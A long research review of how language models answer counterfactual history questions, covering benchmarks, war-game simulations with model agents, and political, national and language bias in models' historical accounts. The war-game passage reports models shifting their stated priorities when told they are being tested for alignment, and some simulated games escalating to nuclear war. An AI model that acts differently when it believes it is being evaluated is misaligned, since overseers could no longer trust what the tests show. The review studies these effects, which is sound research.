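Models do noticeably better on obvious cases than on counter-intuitive ones only when they reason step by step. The published averages imply that models given the plain question got roughly 70 to 73 percent of obvious cases right, about the same as the 70 percent for counter-intuitive cases. With step-by-step reasoning, accuracy rose to at least 96 percent on obvious cases but only 83.8 percent on counter-intuitive ones. This supports the intuition account, but the result depends on eight counter-intuitive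 cases, and the two hardest could account for most of the shortfall. Average accuracy on the other six over all prompts is about 79 percent, higher than on the obvious cases.

Yanjie He calls intuition the dominant factor and cites a figure of 0.671, which is the share of the unexplained variation in correctness that lies between cases rather than between different answers to the same case. The variance between cases was 6.706, and a logistic regression of this kind fixes the remaining variance at about 3.29, so the share is 6.706 / (6.706 + 3.29) = 0.671. Some cases were therefore much harder than others, but the regression already included the intuition labels, so 0.671 measures only differences that the labels left unexplained. Those differences could come from variation in intuitiveness that the labels were too coarse to capture, from a political leaning that helps on some cases and hurts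 on others, or from the facts of each episode.

The wrong answers could also come from the wording, because the prompts never state what an increase or decrease is measured against. If the daycare centres had not introduced fines, fewer parents would have been late than actually were, so the official answer is "decrease". But compared with the weeks before the fines, lateness would probably have stayed about the same, and a model that reads the question this way will answer "no significant change". A model can also overlook the word "not". California's tobacco programme reduced smoking, so the correct answer is that smoking would have increased without it, but a model that reports the programme's actual effect will answer "decrease". When the correct answer was "increase", 72 percent of wrong answers were "decrease". Yanjie He takes these reversals as a sign of intuition, but in obvious cases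 it is more likely that the model overlooked the "not". Step-by-step prompts may have helped partly because they made models work out what the question was comparing.

The labels are uncertain too. Yanjie He assigned them, then asked three people with backgrounds in economics, statistics and medicine to predict the findings. They were right 63 to 65 percent of the time, and their agreement was only fair (a kappa of 0.32). Replacing the labels with the share of these people who predicted correctly gave similar results, but three people are a small sample for judging what the public finds intuitive.

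GPT-5.2 did as well on counter-intuitive cases as on the rest, so the reason the other three models did worse on them is not a fixed limit of language models. All four models are older than the leading models of December 2026.

### Recoding the cases by political direction

Whether a finding seems intuitive can depend on the reader's politics. Yanjie He labels the right-to-carry finding counter-intuitive because it contradicts the theory that armed citizens deter criminals, but many supporters of gun control would call it obvious.

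To separate intuition from ideology, coders who have not seen the models' answers could mark which political side would welcome each finding. The table shows one plausible coding. The top-right example is not in the benchmark.

| | The left would welcome the finding | The right would welcome the finding |
|---|---|---|
| Obvious | Gun deaths would have been higher without Australia's 1996 gun buyback | Queues for petrol would have been shorter without American price controls in the 1970s |
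| Counter-intuitive | Violent crime would have been lower without right-to-carry laws | Employers would have hired more young Black men without "Ban the Box" laws, which remove questions about criminal records from job applications |

If intuition causes the errors, models should do badly on the bottom row, whichever side would welcome the finding. If a left-wing leaning causes them, models should do badly on the right-hand column, including its obvious cases. A right-wing leaning should cause errors in the left-hand column.

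The right-to-carry result counts against a simple left-wing leaning. Survey studies have mostly found that models lean liberal. If models carried this leaning into their what-if answers, they should have found that question easy, but it was the hardest of the 40. How to interpret the mistakes depends on which wrong answer a model gave. "Crime would have increased" is what a supporter of gun rights would expect, while "no significant change" could reflect the long academic dispute over these laws.

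The two hardest cases do both involve a general belief that deterrence works. Someone who believes this will expect fines to reduce lateness and armed citizens to reduce crime. But the benchmark also asks about the death penalty and murder, where the correct answer is that there was no deterrent effect. Even if all of the models' mistakes on the yes/no questions had been on that case, about 82 percent of the answers to it would still have been correct. So either the models don't apply the belief consistently or the yes/no format hid it.

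The present 40 cases could not separate the effects of intuition and politics, because the two overlap in them. At least nine of the 13 obvious cases are government programmes that did what their supporters hoped, including Head Start preschools, Mexico's cash transfers to poor families and India's rural job guarantee. A model whose answers favoured government programmes would do well on these even without intuition. There are also only eight counter-intuitive directional cases to divide between left and right, and repeating each question 200 times does not add cases. A better version would have several dozen cases in each cell of the table and a stated comparison, such as "higher or lower than it actually was". The regression could then include the political coding alongside the intuition labels, and mirrored questions could test any remaining leaning.

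### Missing steps in open-ended answers

A user who asks a language model about a war that never happened usually gets several paragraphs rather than one word. Wang and colleagues built WhatIfBench, a set of 220 open questions, to judge such answers. They collected 611 candidate questions from sources such as Quora, an alternate-history forum and the *xkcd* "What If?" site, and kept those with a clear hypothetical change and more than one step between cause and consequence.

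The scoring has two parts. First, a language model (GPT-5.4) splits the answer into separate claims and draws an arrow wherever one claim is supposed to cause another. It accepts an arrow only if the answer itself states the connection, and the link score is the percentage of arrows accepted. Second, the same model marks the answer from 1 to 10 on criteria written for that question, such as whether it covers the main mechanisms and acknowledges uncertainty. The final score is the average of the two parts, on a scale from 0 to 100.

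| Model | Link score, science and technology | Link score, history and society | Final score, all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 72.8 | 57.4 | 64.62 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 69.1 | 57.7 | 59.11 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 68.4 | 52.3 | 56.33 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 64.4 | 49.5 | 55.12 |
| Qwen3-Max | 64.9 | 49.4 | 52.26 |
| GLM-5.1 | 57.7 | 49.6 | 51.99 |

All six models had lower link scores on history and society than on science and technology. Wang and colleagues also sorted the failures in weak answers, those with a final score below 60. For every model, the most common failure was a missing or unsupported causal step. The share of weak answers with this failure ranged from 49 percent for GPT-5.5 to 70 percent for DeepSeek V4 Pro. A second Claude model regraded all the answers and ranked the six models in the same order, so the results do not seem to depend on which company's model does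 the judging.

The answer about American women flying in combat in the Second World War shows why missing steps matter. On the criteria, it scored 5 out of 10 overall but only 3 for explaining how the policy could have come about. It predicts lasting progress without explaining why the United States allowed women to fly in combat. If attitudes to women had already become more equal by the 1930s, those attitudes might have led to postwar progress towards equal pay with or without the pilots. If a desperate shortage of men forced the change, the armed forces might have reversed it in 1945.

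When an answer skips steps in a chain of causes, a general principle can fill the gap. Readers can check a complete chain against documents or dates at several points. But if an answer jumps from "women flew in combat" to "equal pay came sooner", only a general principle supports the jump, and readers who share that principle may not notice that anything is missing.

The benchmark cannot show the political direction of such principles, since answers with opposite politics can earn the same mark. A clearly stated link can also pass even if it is historically false, since the judge checks only whether the answer states it. To measure political direction, researchers could write down the principle that each rejected link in the answers to the 79 questions on history and society would need, then have coders mark which side would favour it. If weak reasoning were the whole explanation, the principles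 should show no consistent political direction, whereas an ideology would make them lean the same way across unrelated questions. This test would also need a politically balanced set of questions.

Low link scores may partly reflect how models write rather than how they reason. The standard prompt asked for a direct answer, which does little to encourage a model to spell out every step. When Wang and colleagues gave GPT-5.5 a prompt designed for causal reasoning, its link score on history and society rose from 57.4 to 68.3, while its score on science and technology fell from 72.8 to 64.0. With another such prompt, the two scores were almost equal, at 69.6 and 69.2. For this model at least, the weakness on history therefore depends on the prompt. Asking for the steps would also help anyone looking for ideology, because the answers would state more of the connecting principles.

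### Wars replayed by model agents

Some researchers let models act out the altered history instead of describing it. In the 2023 paper *War and Peace (WarAgent)*, eight model-driven agents played the powers of 1914 under disguised names. Each agent received a profile of its country's leadership, armed forces, resources, history, policy and public mood. With the archduke's assassination as the trigger, a world war broke out in every run. However, Britain declared war on Germany in only one of the seven runs with GPT-4, the best of the three models tested.

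The researchers then replaced the assassination with three alternatives and ran each three times. When they told the agents that the day was sunny and nothing special had happened, the powers formed alliances and mobilised but never fought. A naval clash between Britain and Germany led to war in one run of three, and a battle between Austria-Hungary and Russia over the Dardanelles led to war in two. Six of the nine runs therefore stayed peaceful, which hardly supports the researchers' conclusion that a war like the First World War was bound to happen eventually. Three runs per alternative are also too few to estimate a probability. If war broke out half the time, all three runs would still be peaceful one time in eight.

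The agents responded more to the motives described in their profiles than to troop numbers. Cutting the German army to a third of its size and tripling the French one made no clear difference, and neither did similar changes to population and wealth. But France and Germany stopped fighting each other when the researchers deleted the old grievances between them. The United States sought alliances with Britain and France in all three runs once its stated policy changed from "Keep safe and keep rich" to seeking more influence in the world. An instruction to be cautious prevented war for all ten rounds. The experimenters wrote these descriptions, so much of what looks like a model's theory of war may have come from the experimenters.

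*Does the story you hand an AI decide its answer?* separates the influence of theory from that of facts more cleanly by using invented countries. Two models made 600 forecasts of whether 20 imaginary nations would collapse, using different theories of history. The choice of theory moved the forecasts up or down together but left the ranking of the nations almost unchanged (a correlation of 0.98), so the facts about each nation largely decided which ones looked fragile. Someone who asks a single historical what-if sees only one case, so they cannot tell how much of the answer comes from the general level of pessimism set by the theory.

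Another problem with replaying real events is that models know how they ended. *WarAgent* tested for this by training GPT-3.5 on 108 examples of an imaginary history in which the 1914 crisis ended peacefully. World war still broke out in the simulation, and the paper took this as a sign that the agents were reasoning rather than remembering. But the agents played under disguised names, so they may not have connected the imaginary history with the simulation. The default instructions also told them they were in a war game and should try to win.

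Simulations of nuclear crises suggest that models' choices can depend a good deal on whether the history is recognisable. In *Increasing AI Explainability by LLM Driven Standard Processes* (2025), models played a short version of the Cuban missile crisis 60 times, and 93 percent of the paths ended in de-escalation, as the real crisis did. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), models played two fictional powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union, and some games reached strategic nuclear war within four or five turns. The two studies also used different models and rules, so the familiar names may not explain the different outcomes. Running the same game with real and fictional names would show how much the names matter.

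The software can also favour the real outcome. The Cuban simulation in *From Script to Stage* follows a storyline, and in its published procedure a supervising agent injects a "correction event" whenever the action departs from that storyline. This builds a second-order counterfactual into the program. If such a rule is active during a what-if, a return to the historical course is not evidence of what the model believes or what would have happened.

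Disguising names does not remove hindsight. According to Broadstreet's *History LLMs*, no prompt can make a modern model forget what it has learned about later events, just as a historian of the Munich Agreement cannot forget the Second World War. Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens (2025), in *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?*, found that showing a current model examples of period prose did not make it write like the period, and they tentatively concluded that researchers may need models trained on historical text from the start. *When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (2026) avoids the problem by using a 2026 Middle East conflict that was still unfolding. Models answered questions at 11 points in the crisis, using only what the public knew at the time. This method tests forecasting without hindsight, but it cannot be applied to a what-if about 1914.

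*AI as a Tool for Simulation-Based Experiments in Literary Studies* presents simulated outcomes as a new kind of evidence for causal claims about history, because they show which outcomes the training text makes likely. Simulated outcomes are useful evidence about the assumptions in that text, but they are evidence about the past only as far as those assumptions are correct.

Abstract games show more clearly what agents respond to, since the agents have no famous outcome to remember. In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, Chupilkin (2026) had agents choose repeatedly between attacking and doing nothing. With two agents and an unknown number of rounds, 65 percent of games ended in war. Letting the agents exchange messages reduced this to 42.5 percent, while telling them the game would last exactly ten rounds raised it to 100 percent. Standard game theory predicts the last result, because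 restraint in the final round protects no future cooperation, and the same reasoning then applies to every earlier round. Someone who saw only the ten-round games might call the models hawkish, though the rules alone could account for the attacks.

A model's priorities about war can depend on whether it is told that it is being tested. In *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, Chupilkin (2026) asked 20 recent models to rate from 0 to 100 how willing they would be, as a national leader, to start a war. Adding the sentence "You are tested for alignment with human values" lowered the average from 20.7 to 7.3, and every model became less willing. Without that sentence, the chance of success was the most important factor for 17 of the 20 models. With it, the chance of success remained most important for eight, and civilian casualties mattered most for the other 12.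 An obvious test of a model's general commitments may therefore record priorities that the model would not apply when an ordinary user asks about July 1914.

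## Observed accounts of real history: political leaning, national viewpoint and effects on readers

An answer to a what-if question about the past starts from an account of what really happened, including who the main actors were, what they wanted and how much harm they did. If a model's account of an event is slanted, its what-if answers about that event may be slanted too. Researchers have studied models' accounts of real events much more than their what-if answers. The studies of real events did not include what-if questions, so they show only how models select and frame facts. But they suggest that a left-right scale misses much of the variation between accounts, which also differ by national viewpoint and the language of the question.

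### Descriptions of political figures

Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of Their Creators*, asked 19 models to describe 3,991 politicians, activists, writers and other politically important people. They used plain prompts, such as "Tell me about Edward Snowden," and worked in the six official languages of the United Nations. In a new conversation, they gave each description back to the model that wrote it and asked it to rate what the writer probably thought of the person, from "very negative" to "very positive". The journal *npj Artificial Intelligence* has since published the study, as Dolan (2026) reports in *AI models tend to reflect the political ideologies of their creators*.

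Differences between models and between languages are more informative about bias than a favourable description alone, since some people deserve one. To find patterns in these differences, Buyl and colleagues gave each person political tags, such as support for the European Union or opposition to it, and averaged the ratings for each of the 61 tags. They then looked for the scale along which these averages varied most. In the preprint, that scale accounted for 54.7 percent of the variation and ran from progressive pluralism to conservative nationalism. The next scale accounted for only 11.3 percent and ran from criticism of China to support for a multipolar, free-market world order.

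The main scale seems to run from left to right, but it also separates the languages. Answers in English, French and Spanish were mostly towards the progressive end, and answers in Arabic, Chinese and Russian were mostly towards the other. American models answering in English were more favourable to Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists, while Chinese models answering in Chinese were more favourable to Soviet, Russian, North Korean and Chinese leaders. American Republicans and Democrats have both supported Hong Kong's opposition, so this difference is more national than partisan.

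The American models also differed from one another, along lines closer to a left-right divide. Google's Gemini was more favourable to people associated with equality, inclusion and the environment, while xAI's Grok was more favourable to those associated with national sovereignty and economic self-reliance. The OpenAI and Anthropic models were more like Grok than like Gemini. These positions are only relative, so they don't conflict with Aldahoul and colleagues' finding that models' survey answers lean Democratic. All 19 models date from 2024 or earlier.

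How a model describes a leader could well affect its answers to what-ifs that remove that leader. For example, a model that credits Mikhail Gorbachev with ending the Cold War peacefully might predict a more violent 1990s without him, while one that describes him as presiding over a collapse already under way might predict that the decade would have gone much the same.

### Rival national accounts of the same event

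*Geopolitical biases in LLMs* covers 109 events involving the United States, Britain, China and the Soviet Union, such as the First Opium War and the Korean War. The researchers gave four models a neutral description of each event and two national accounts of it, without labelling the accounts by country. The models could choose either account, call both equally correct or call both wrong. The researchers then repeated the test with the country names added, and again with the names swapped.

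The table shows results for the 14 events between the United States and China, which each model judged three times.

| Model | Chose the American account, no names | Chose the American account, names attached | Called both wrong, no names | Called both wrong, names swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 81.0% | 71.4% | 0.0% | 42.9% |
| GigaChat-Max | 71.4% | 14.3% | 0.0% | 14.3% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 31.0% | 23.8% | 9.5% | 66.7% |
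| Llama 4 Maverick | 28.6% | 38.1% | 4.8% | 76.2% |

The preferences did not simply follow the developer's country. GigaChat-Max, a Russian model, also chose the American account for 64 percent of the events between the United States and the Soviet Union when names were left out. When names were included in the American-Chinese disputes, it mostly called the accounts equally correct. Asking models to be unbiased changed little, but telling them to answer as a Chinese patriot made all four choose the Chinese account at least 92 percent of the time.

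The paper concludes that models are biased towards the United States. That is plausible for GPT-4o-mini, but the evidence is weaker than the percentages make it look. Nobody independently rated the accuracy of the accounts, so a model may have chosen the American account because it was better supported or better written. With only 14 events, a few pairs in which one account was much stronger than the other would change the percentages considerably. The results with swapped names are also hard to interpret. If a prompt attributes Britain's defence of the Opium War to China, "both wrong" may be a sensible reply because the statement is mislabelled.

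Mirrored questions about invented conflicts avoid these problems. *Poli-Bias* (Abboud, Djuhera and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models with 5,600 mirrored pairs of prompts about violations of international law set in the future. One prompt in a pair might describe Russia attacking Ukraine, and the other Ukraine attacking Russia in the same way. Another model then scored each pair of answers from 0 to 15 for how unevenly they treated the two countries.

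All seven models were less even-handed about countries in conflict or tension than about fictional or uncontested ones. Their average scores for the contested pairs ranged from 2.87 to 4.96, 0.50 to 2.11 points higher than their scores for the control pairs. The answers differed mostly in loaded wording and in how they assigned responsibility. Some models refused the task, or called the scenario false, for only one of the two countries.

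Researchers disagree about whether such preferences follow the developer's nationality. *PowerBench* (2026) tested 24 models on requests that would shift power between countries. Contrary to its hypothesis, the geopolitical bias ran in the same direction in American and Chinese models. Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, found that models from six of seven developers moved towards the developer's own country or region during the later stage of training. Both results could be true, since a Chinese model could move towards China in training and still favour the United States overall.

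Many what-if questions about wars involve national loyalties that a left-right scale does not measure. In the Pig War of 1859, Britain and the United States nearly fought over islands off the Pacific coast after an American settler shot a pig. An answer about who would have won might favor either country without favoring the left or the right. Other answers can combine national and political leanings. For example, the claim that the Cold War would have lasted much longer without Ronald Reagan suits American conservatives and also credits the United States with the Soviet retreat.

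A test of historical what-ifs should code each answer by both the political side that would welcome it and the country it presents favourably. Otherwise, a model that favours American accounts could look right-wing on Cold War questions and left-wing on New Deal questions, even though the same national preference explains both.

### The language of the question

A model that gives different accounts in different languages does not have one fixed national viewpoint. *A Cross-Lingual Analysis of Bias in Large Language Models Using Romanian History* (Cocu, Cristia and Dumitran, 2025) tested 13 models on 14 disputed statements in Romanian, Hungarian, Russian and English. For each statement, the models answered yes or no, rated their agreement from 1 to 10, and wrote a short essay.

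Answers in Romanian differed most from those in Hungarian. One statement was that Transylvania, which passed from Hungary to Romania after the First World War, was "predominantly Romanian" in 1918. Answers in Hungarian often departed from the overall consensus, with an agreement score of 0.38 out of 1. In the 1910 census, a little over half the population of the wider region gave Romanian as their language, so part of the dispute may be over what "predominantly" means.

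Models also contradicted themselves within a single language. When Cocu and colleagues asked the yes-or-no questions four times, models gave the same answer every time in 75 percent of cases in English and Hungarian, and 81 percent in Russian. Some models said yes to a statement and then gave it a low rating. A single reversal between Romanian and Hungarian is weak evidence of a national viewpoint, because the same model might have reversed itself if asked again in Romanian.

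Some of the statements come close to what-ifs. For example, the statement that Romanian resistance to the Ottomans defended Western Europe implies that Ottoman armies would otherwise have advanced further west. Agreeing with it requires a belief about Ottoman plans and supply lines as well as knowledge of the battles.

The language of a question can also affect which people a model mentions. *Same question, different history* (Guey, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models with questions about 21 disputed inventions and discoveries in 12 languages. Models named the Russian physicist Alexander Popov in 85 percent of answers about the invention of radio when the question was in Russian, 37 percentage points more than in other languages. His rival Guglielmo Marconi appeared in nearly every answer in every language. Across all the disputes, asking in the language associated with a claimant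 raised the odds that a model would mention that claimant by about 80 percent. The models were mostly adding names rather than favoring one claimant, since only 4.6 percent of answers presented one claimant as the undisputed inventor.

Lim and Röttger (2026), in *Bias in the East, Bias in the West*, compared the effects of language and the developer's country. Two American and two Chinese models wrote on 60 current issues in English and Chinese. On issues concerning China, the share of wholly favourable answers rose from 10.9 percent in English to 30.2 percent in Chinese for the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, and from 6.0 to 22.1 percent for the American GPT-4o-mini. All four models also gave more wholly favourable answers about American issues in Chinese, so part of the rise came from a generally more positive tone in Chinese. On a measure where 0 means identical sets of answers, the average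 difference was 0.066 between languages and 0.056 between American and Chinese models, so language mattered only slightly more than the developer's country.

The most recent models in this group of studies show a similar pattern. Chupilkin (2026), in *Geopolitical Divisions Across Languages in Large Language Models*, had GPT 5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash rate 20 statements about the war in Ukraine in 112 languages. He subtracted average agreement with the pro-Ukrainian statements from average agreement with the pro-Russian ones, giving a balance from −100 to 100 in which negative values favour Ukraine. The models leaned towards Ukraine in every language, but more strongly in Ukrainian (−70) than in Swedish (−54), Russian (−45) or Mandarin (−43).

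Chupilkin then matched countries with their official languages. A more negative balance is more pro-Ukrainian. The balance was less pro-Ukrainian in the languages of countries where the public viewed Russia more favourably (a correlation of 0.57 across 35 countries), and more pro-Ukrainian in the languages of donors that had given more aid for their size (−0.71 across 41 donors). He suggests that competing wartime narratives entered the training text in different languages.

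Models' weaker grasp of some languages could explain part of this pattern. If a model barely understands a language, its ratings of both kinds of statement will tend towards the middle. This moves the balance towards zero, which looks like a shift towards Russia. The least pro-Ukrainian balance, −27, was in Sango, a language of the Central African Republic with little written text. But poor understanding is unlikely to explain the 26-point gap between Ukrainian and Russian, since models are trained on plenty of text in both.

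One of Chupilkin's statements, that Western military aid has done more to prolong the war than to improve the prospects for lasting peace, is close to a what-if because it implies that the war would have been shorter without the aid. He reports results only for all 20 statements together, so the size of the language effect on this one is unknown.

### Omission, false balance and invention

An account can mislead without containing a false sentence. *Do LLMs Rewrite History?* (Ortu, Yook and colleagues, 2026) covers 500 events from 45 countries and regions. It pairs the mainstream scholarly account of each event with a distorted version that a government or political movement had promoted. Five medium-sized models wrote about every event in 11 formats, from textbook passages to social media posts. Three other models judged whether each answer was closer to the scholarly account or the distorted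 one.

With neutral prompts, between 10.6 percent (Grok-3-mini) and 31.6 percent (Mistral-7B) of answers failed this test. When the judges sorted the failures by type, 54.5 percent of GPT-4.1-mini's omitted or softened the worst facts, for example by calling a genocide "population displacement". Another 28.5 percent gave both accounts equal standing, which a badly designed neutrality rule could also cause. Most of the rest contained only small errors, and 0.8 percent presented the distorted version as true. Of all its answers, GPT-4.1-mini softened or omitted important facts in roughly 6 percent and endorsed a distorted account in about 0.1 percent.

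The boundaries between these faults are uncertain. The judges gave exactly the same score only 59 percent of the time, and no historians helped to write the reference accounts. Among the formats, social media posts, museum labels, debate arguments and commemorative speeches had the most failures. But some debate prompts ask for both sides, so an answer that follows the instructions can look like false balance.

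Some failures are clearly factual mistakes rather than political bias. One prompt was for a museum label about a 1957 industrial accident in the Soviet Union. The intended event was the explosion of a nuclear waste tank near Kyshtym, but the prompt did not name the place, and a model described a dam failure that never happened. Celli and Spathulas (2025), in *Cultural Biases of Large Language Models and Humans in Historical Interpretation*, likewise found that people tend to disagree about history because of personal biases, while models disagree when they omit or invent information.

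Ortu and colleagues did not code the distortions as left or right, but their figures by country allow a rough check for political leaning. A left-leaning model might soften Soviet crimes more than Nazi ones. The failure rates were almost the same for Russia (12.2 percent) and Germany (11.4 percent), which each supplied about 15 percent of the events. This is only weak evidence against such a leaning, because the events are not matched for fame or severity.

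Models usually distorted history when users asked them to. When the prompt explicitly requested the revisionist version, between 80.7 and 96.9 percent of answers failed the test. A slanted account of real history, or a slanted answer to a what-if question, may therefore reflect the user's request more than any tendency of the model.

An account of history can omit the fact that a what-if question depends on. For example, the Soviet authorities concealed the Kyshtym disaster for decades. Someone who reads an account that omits this concealment has no reason to ask what would have happened if Moscow had announced the explosion in 1957, and a model that omits the concealment may predict that public knowledge would have changed nothing.

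### Effects on readers

Slanted framing matters more if it changes what readers think. Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026), in *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*, tested this with 1,912 people chosen to resemble the American population. Each person read about the Seattle General Strike of 1919, when 65,000 workers stopped work for five days, and about student protests in 1968 that led universities to set up ethnic studies departments.

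The researchers randomly assigned each participant to read Wikipedia's text or one of three kinds of summary by GPT-4o, a model from 2024. For the default summaries, they asked the model to write as a historian and teacher. For the liberal and conservative summaries, they gave it opinions from survey data to adopt. All the summaries were factually accurate. Participants then answered questions about related present-day issues, such as when strikes are appropriate, and the researchers scored the answers from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal).

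| Text | Average opinion | Difference from Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, liberal framing | 3.67 | +0.21 |
| GPT-4o, default | 3.57 | +0.10 |
| Wikipedia | 3.47 | |
| GPT-4o, conservative framing | 3.36 | −0.11 |

Compared with Wikipedia, the default summaries made readers' opinions more liberal, by about half as much as the deliberately liberal summaries did. The shift from the default summaries was small, at 0.14 standard deviations. If opinions are roughly bell-shaped, a randomly chosen reader of the default text would be more liberal than a randomly chosen Wikipedia reader about 54 percent of the time, where 50 percent would mean no effect. In Yale University's *AI's hidden bias* (2026), Daniel Karell, the study's senior author, also calls the effects modest but says they could compound in people who often ask chatbots for facts, a possibility the experiment did not test.

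The liberal framing moved liberals, moderates and conservatives by similar amounts (0.18 to 0.21 points), while the conservative framing had a statistically significant effect only on conservatives. The default summaries had no significant effect on any of the three groups. Small effects are harder to detect in smaller groups, but a further analysis found moderate support for no effect. The overall result for the default summaries is therefore less certain than the result for the liberal framing.

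The experiment had no group that read nothing, so it also cannot show whether GPT-4o made readers more liberal or Wikipedia made them more conservative. Wikipedia is not a neutral standard either. *The Rashomon Wikipedia* (2026), which compares five language editions on three contested events in Romanian history, finds bias in which facts are included and which authorities are trusted. Comparing the GPT-4o summaries with one another avoids this problem. On average, readers of the default summaries were 0.10 points from readers of the liberal-framed summaries and 0.21 points from readers of the conservative-framed ones, although these gaps depend on how strongly each prompt pushed the model.

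Both events were left-wing protests, so a summary sympathetic to its main characters would look liberal even if the model had no political leaning. Shu and colleagues checked this by having GPT-4o summarise other events, including anti-union protests and anti-Black race riots. The default summaries still tended to have a liberal framing, including with a simpler instruction that gave the model no expert role. This is better evidence of a political leaning than the summaries of the two protests alone, because sympathy for the main characters would have pushed these accounts away from a liberal framing.

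The researchers chose events that few people know much about. Karell thinks accounts of famous events, such as the attacks of September 11, would probably have had no effect on readers, because they already have firm views about them (Dolan, 2026, *Relying on AI chatbots for historical facts can influence your political beliefs*). People often ask what-if questions about famous wars and leaders, and framing may matter less for those than for questions about a little-known strike.

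### From a slanted account to a slanted what-if

Nobody has yet shown that a model with a slanted account of an event also gives slanted answers to what-if questions about it. One need not lead to the other, because general beliefs also shape what-if answers, as they did for Tetlock's experts. A model could describe a strike sympathetically and still predict, from textbook economics, that a longer strike would have achieved nothing.

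Researchers could extend the regression test by asking the model, in a separate conversation, to describe what actually happened in each episode. Coders would score the slant of these accounts without seeing the what-if answers. If the episodes with the most slanted accounts also had the most slanted what-if answers, after controlling for the facts of each episode, the two kinds of slant would at least be related.

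That would not show that the account affects the what-if answer, since a general commitment might shape both. To test this, researchers would write the accounts themselves and ask the model the same question after each one. For the Seattle strike, they could ask whether the workers would have won higher pay if the mayor had not threatened to use troops. Two accounts could give the same facts, with one emphasizing the strikers' orderly kitchens and milk deliveries and the other the city's fear of revolution. A third could keep the tone of the first but leave out the pressure from national union leaders to end the strike. Comparing the answers would show whether the model responds to framing, to missing facts or to neither.

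Researchers could then estimate how much of a model's leaning comes from its account of real history. In an invented example, a model's default accounts are half a point more liberal than balanced ones on the coders' scale, and each extra point makes a left-coded what-if answer 6 percentage points more likely. The slant in the accounts would then add about 3 percentage points. If the model gave left-coded answers 20 percentage points more often than the evidence justified, the other 17 or so would have to come from elsewhere, such as the model's general commitments.

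The same method would work for national viewpoints. Researchers could ask a model in Ukrainian and in Russian whether the war in Ukraine would have ended sooner without Western weapons, first with no background and then with the same account of the war, translated into both languages. If the answers differed at first but matched once the model had the shared account, the difference probably came from which facts the model recalls in each language. If they still differed, the model would be drawing different conclusions from the same facts.

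## Training experiments: where a leaning could come from

If a model's answers to historical what-ifs lean one way, the leaning must come from its training or from its conversation with the user. Researchers have tested several possible sources by changing a model's training, its prompt or its internal activity. They measured the effects on political opinions, economic predictions and the slant of answers about history, but not on what-ifs. The experiments therefore show how a leaning could arise, but they don't show which cause matters most for what-ifs.

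### The training text

Shangbin Feng and colleagues showed in *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks* (2023) that partisan text can change a model's politics. They further trained small existing models, including GPT-2, on left-leaning or right-leaning news and social media posts. The models' answers to a political questionnaire generally moved towards the politics of the text. When the researchers then trained the models to detect hate speech, those given left-leaning text were better at recognising attacks on minorities, and those given right-leaning text were better at recognising attacks on groups such as white people. The slant therefore affected a task that, like answering a historical what-if question, did not ask for an opinion.

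Ordinary training text is less partisan than Feng's, but it isn't balanced. In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) sampled documents from the training data of three open models and had two language models classify each one as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral.

| Collection | Used for | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Left-leaning documents per right-leaning one |
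|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 | OLMo 3, main pretraining | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 |
| Dolmino 3 | OLMo 3, late pretraining | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 |
| RefinedWeb | Falcon 2, pretraining | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.27 |
| The Pile | Pythia, pretraining | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 |
| Sample answers | OLMo 3, tuning | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.28 |
| Preferred and rejected answers | OLMo 3, tuning | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.46 |

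The true imbalance may be larger, because the classifier identified only 59 percent of left-leaning articles, compared with 75 percent of right-leaning ones, in a test on news articles that people had already labelled. A separate count based on the known politics of news outlets showed an imbalance in the same direction in three of the pretraining collections.

Ceron and colleagues also compared the positions in the training text with the models' own positions on eight policy issues, such as migration and welfare. The average correlation was 0.88, and it was already above 0.9 for the base version of OLMo 3. Models that absorb opinions from their training text would show this pattern. But the pretraining collections also correlated with one another at 0.96 on average, so a model's positions would probably match a collection it was not trained on almost as well. The researchers say that the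 correlation does not establish a cause.

We can also learn little about historical writing from these figures. The classifier sorted documents by whether they take a side, and it labelled more than 90 percent of each collection neutral. It could easily give that label to a history of the New Deal that assumes public spending ended the Depression, but a model might still learn from that history the connecting principle it later uses in a what-if.

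### What scholars choose to study

A body of writing can be slanted overall even if every work in it is sound. The models that Lee and colleagues tested gave pro-government answers about as often as published findings were pro-government. Most of their tilt therefore matches the literature's, but it is unknown whether the literature accurately reflects the effects of policy.

Selection may be a bigger problem in history, because wars attract far more attention than disputes that ended quietly. In an invented example, concessions settle 80 of 100 international disputes and fail in the other 20. If historians write one book about each success and 20 about each failure, 400 of the 480 books (83 percent) will describe a failed concession. A model trained on those books might give hawkish what-if answers, such as that weakness invites aggression, even if none of the historians were hawkish. Balancing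 left-wing and right-wing authors would not remove this slant.

### Instruction tuning

Developers could also introduce a leaning when they train a base model to answer questions. Lee and colleagues tested this with two pairs of Qwen models on their contested economic items.

| Model | Version | Accuracy, contested items | Accuracy gap (points) | Directional error score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3-14B | Base | 44.3% | +11.5 | −2.0 |
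| Qwen 3-14B | Instruction-tuned | 52.2% | +16.4 | +9.6 |
| Qwen 3-8B | Base | 46.3% | +9.9 | +1.9 |
| Qwen 3-8B | Instruction-tuned | 57.5% | +20.3 | +16.9 |

Lee and colleagues conclude that the asymmetry begins in pretraining and that tuning may sharpen it. But both base models have directional error scores near zero, which is what a model would score if it guessed each direction as often as published findings go that way. The base models may therefore have learned only those frequencies. The models' errors begin to lean pro-government after tuning.

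The evidence for this is weak. Chance alone could change the difference between two such error scores by roughly 15 points, and the increases were 11.6 and 15.0. The two pairs also come from one model family and one developer, so they aren't independent experiments. Base models are bad at following instructions, so some of their answers may have been close to random. Random answers favour neither side, so tuning could reveal an existing leaning by making the model answer the question properly.

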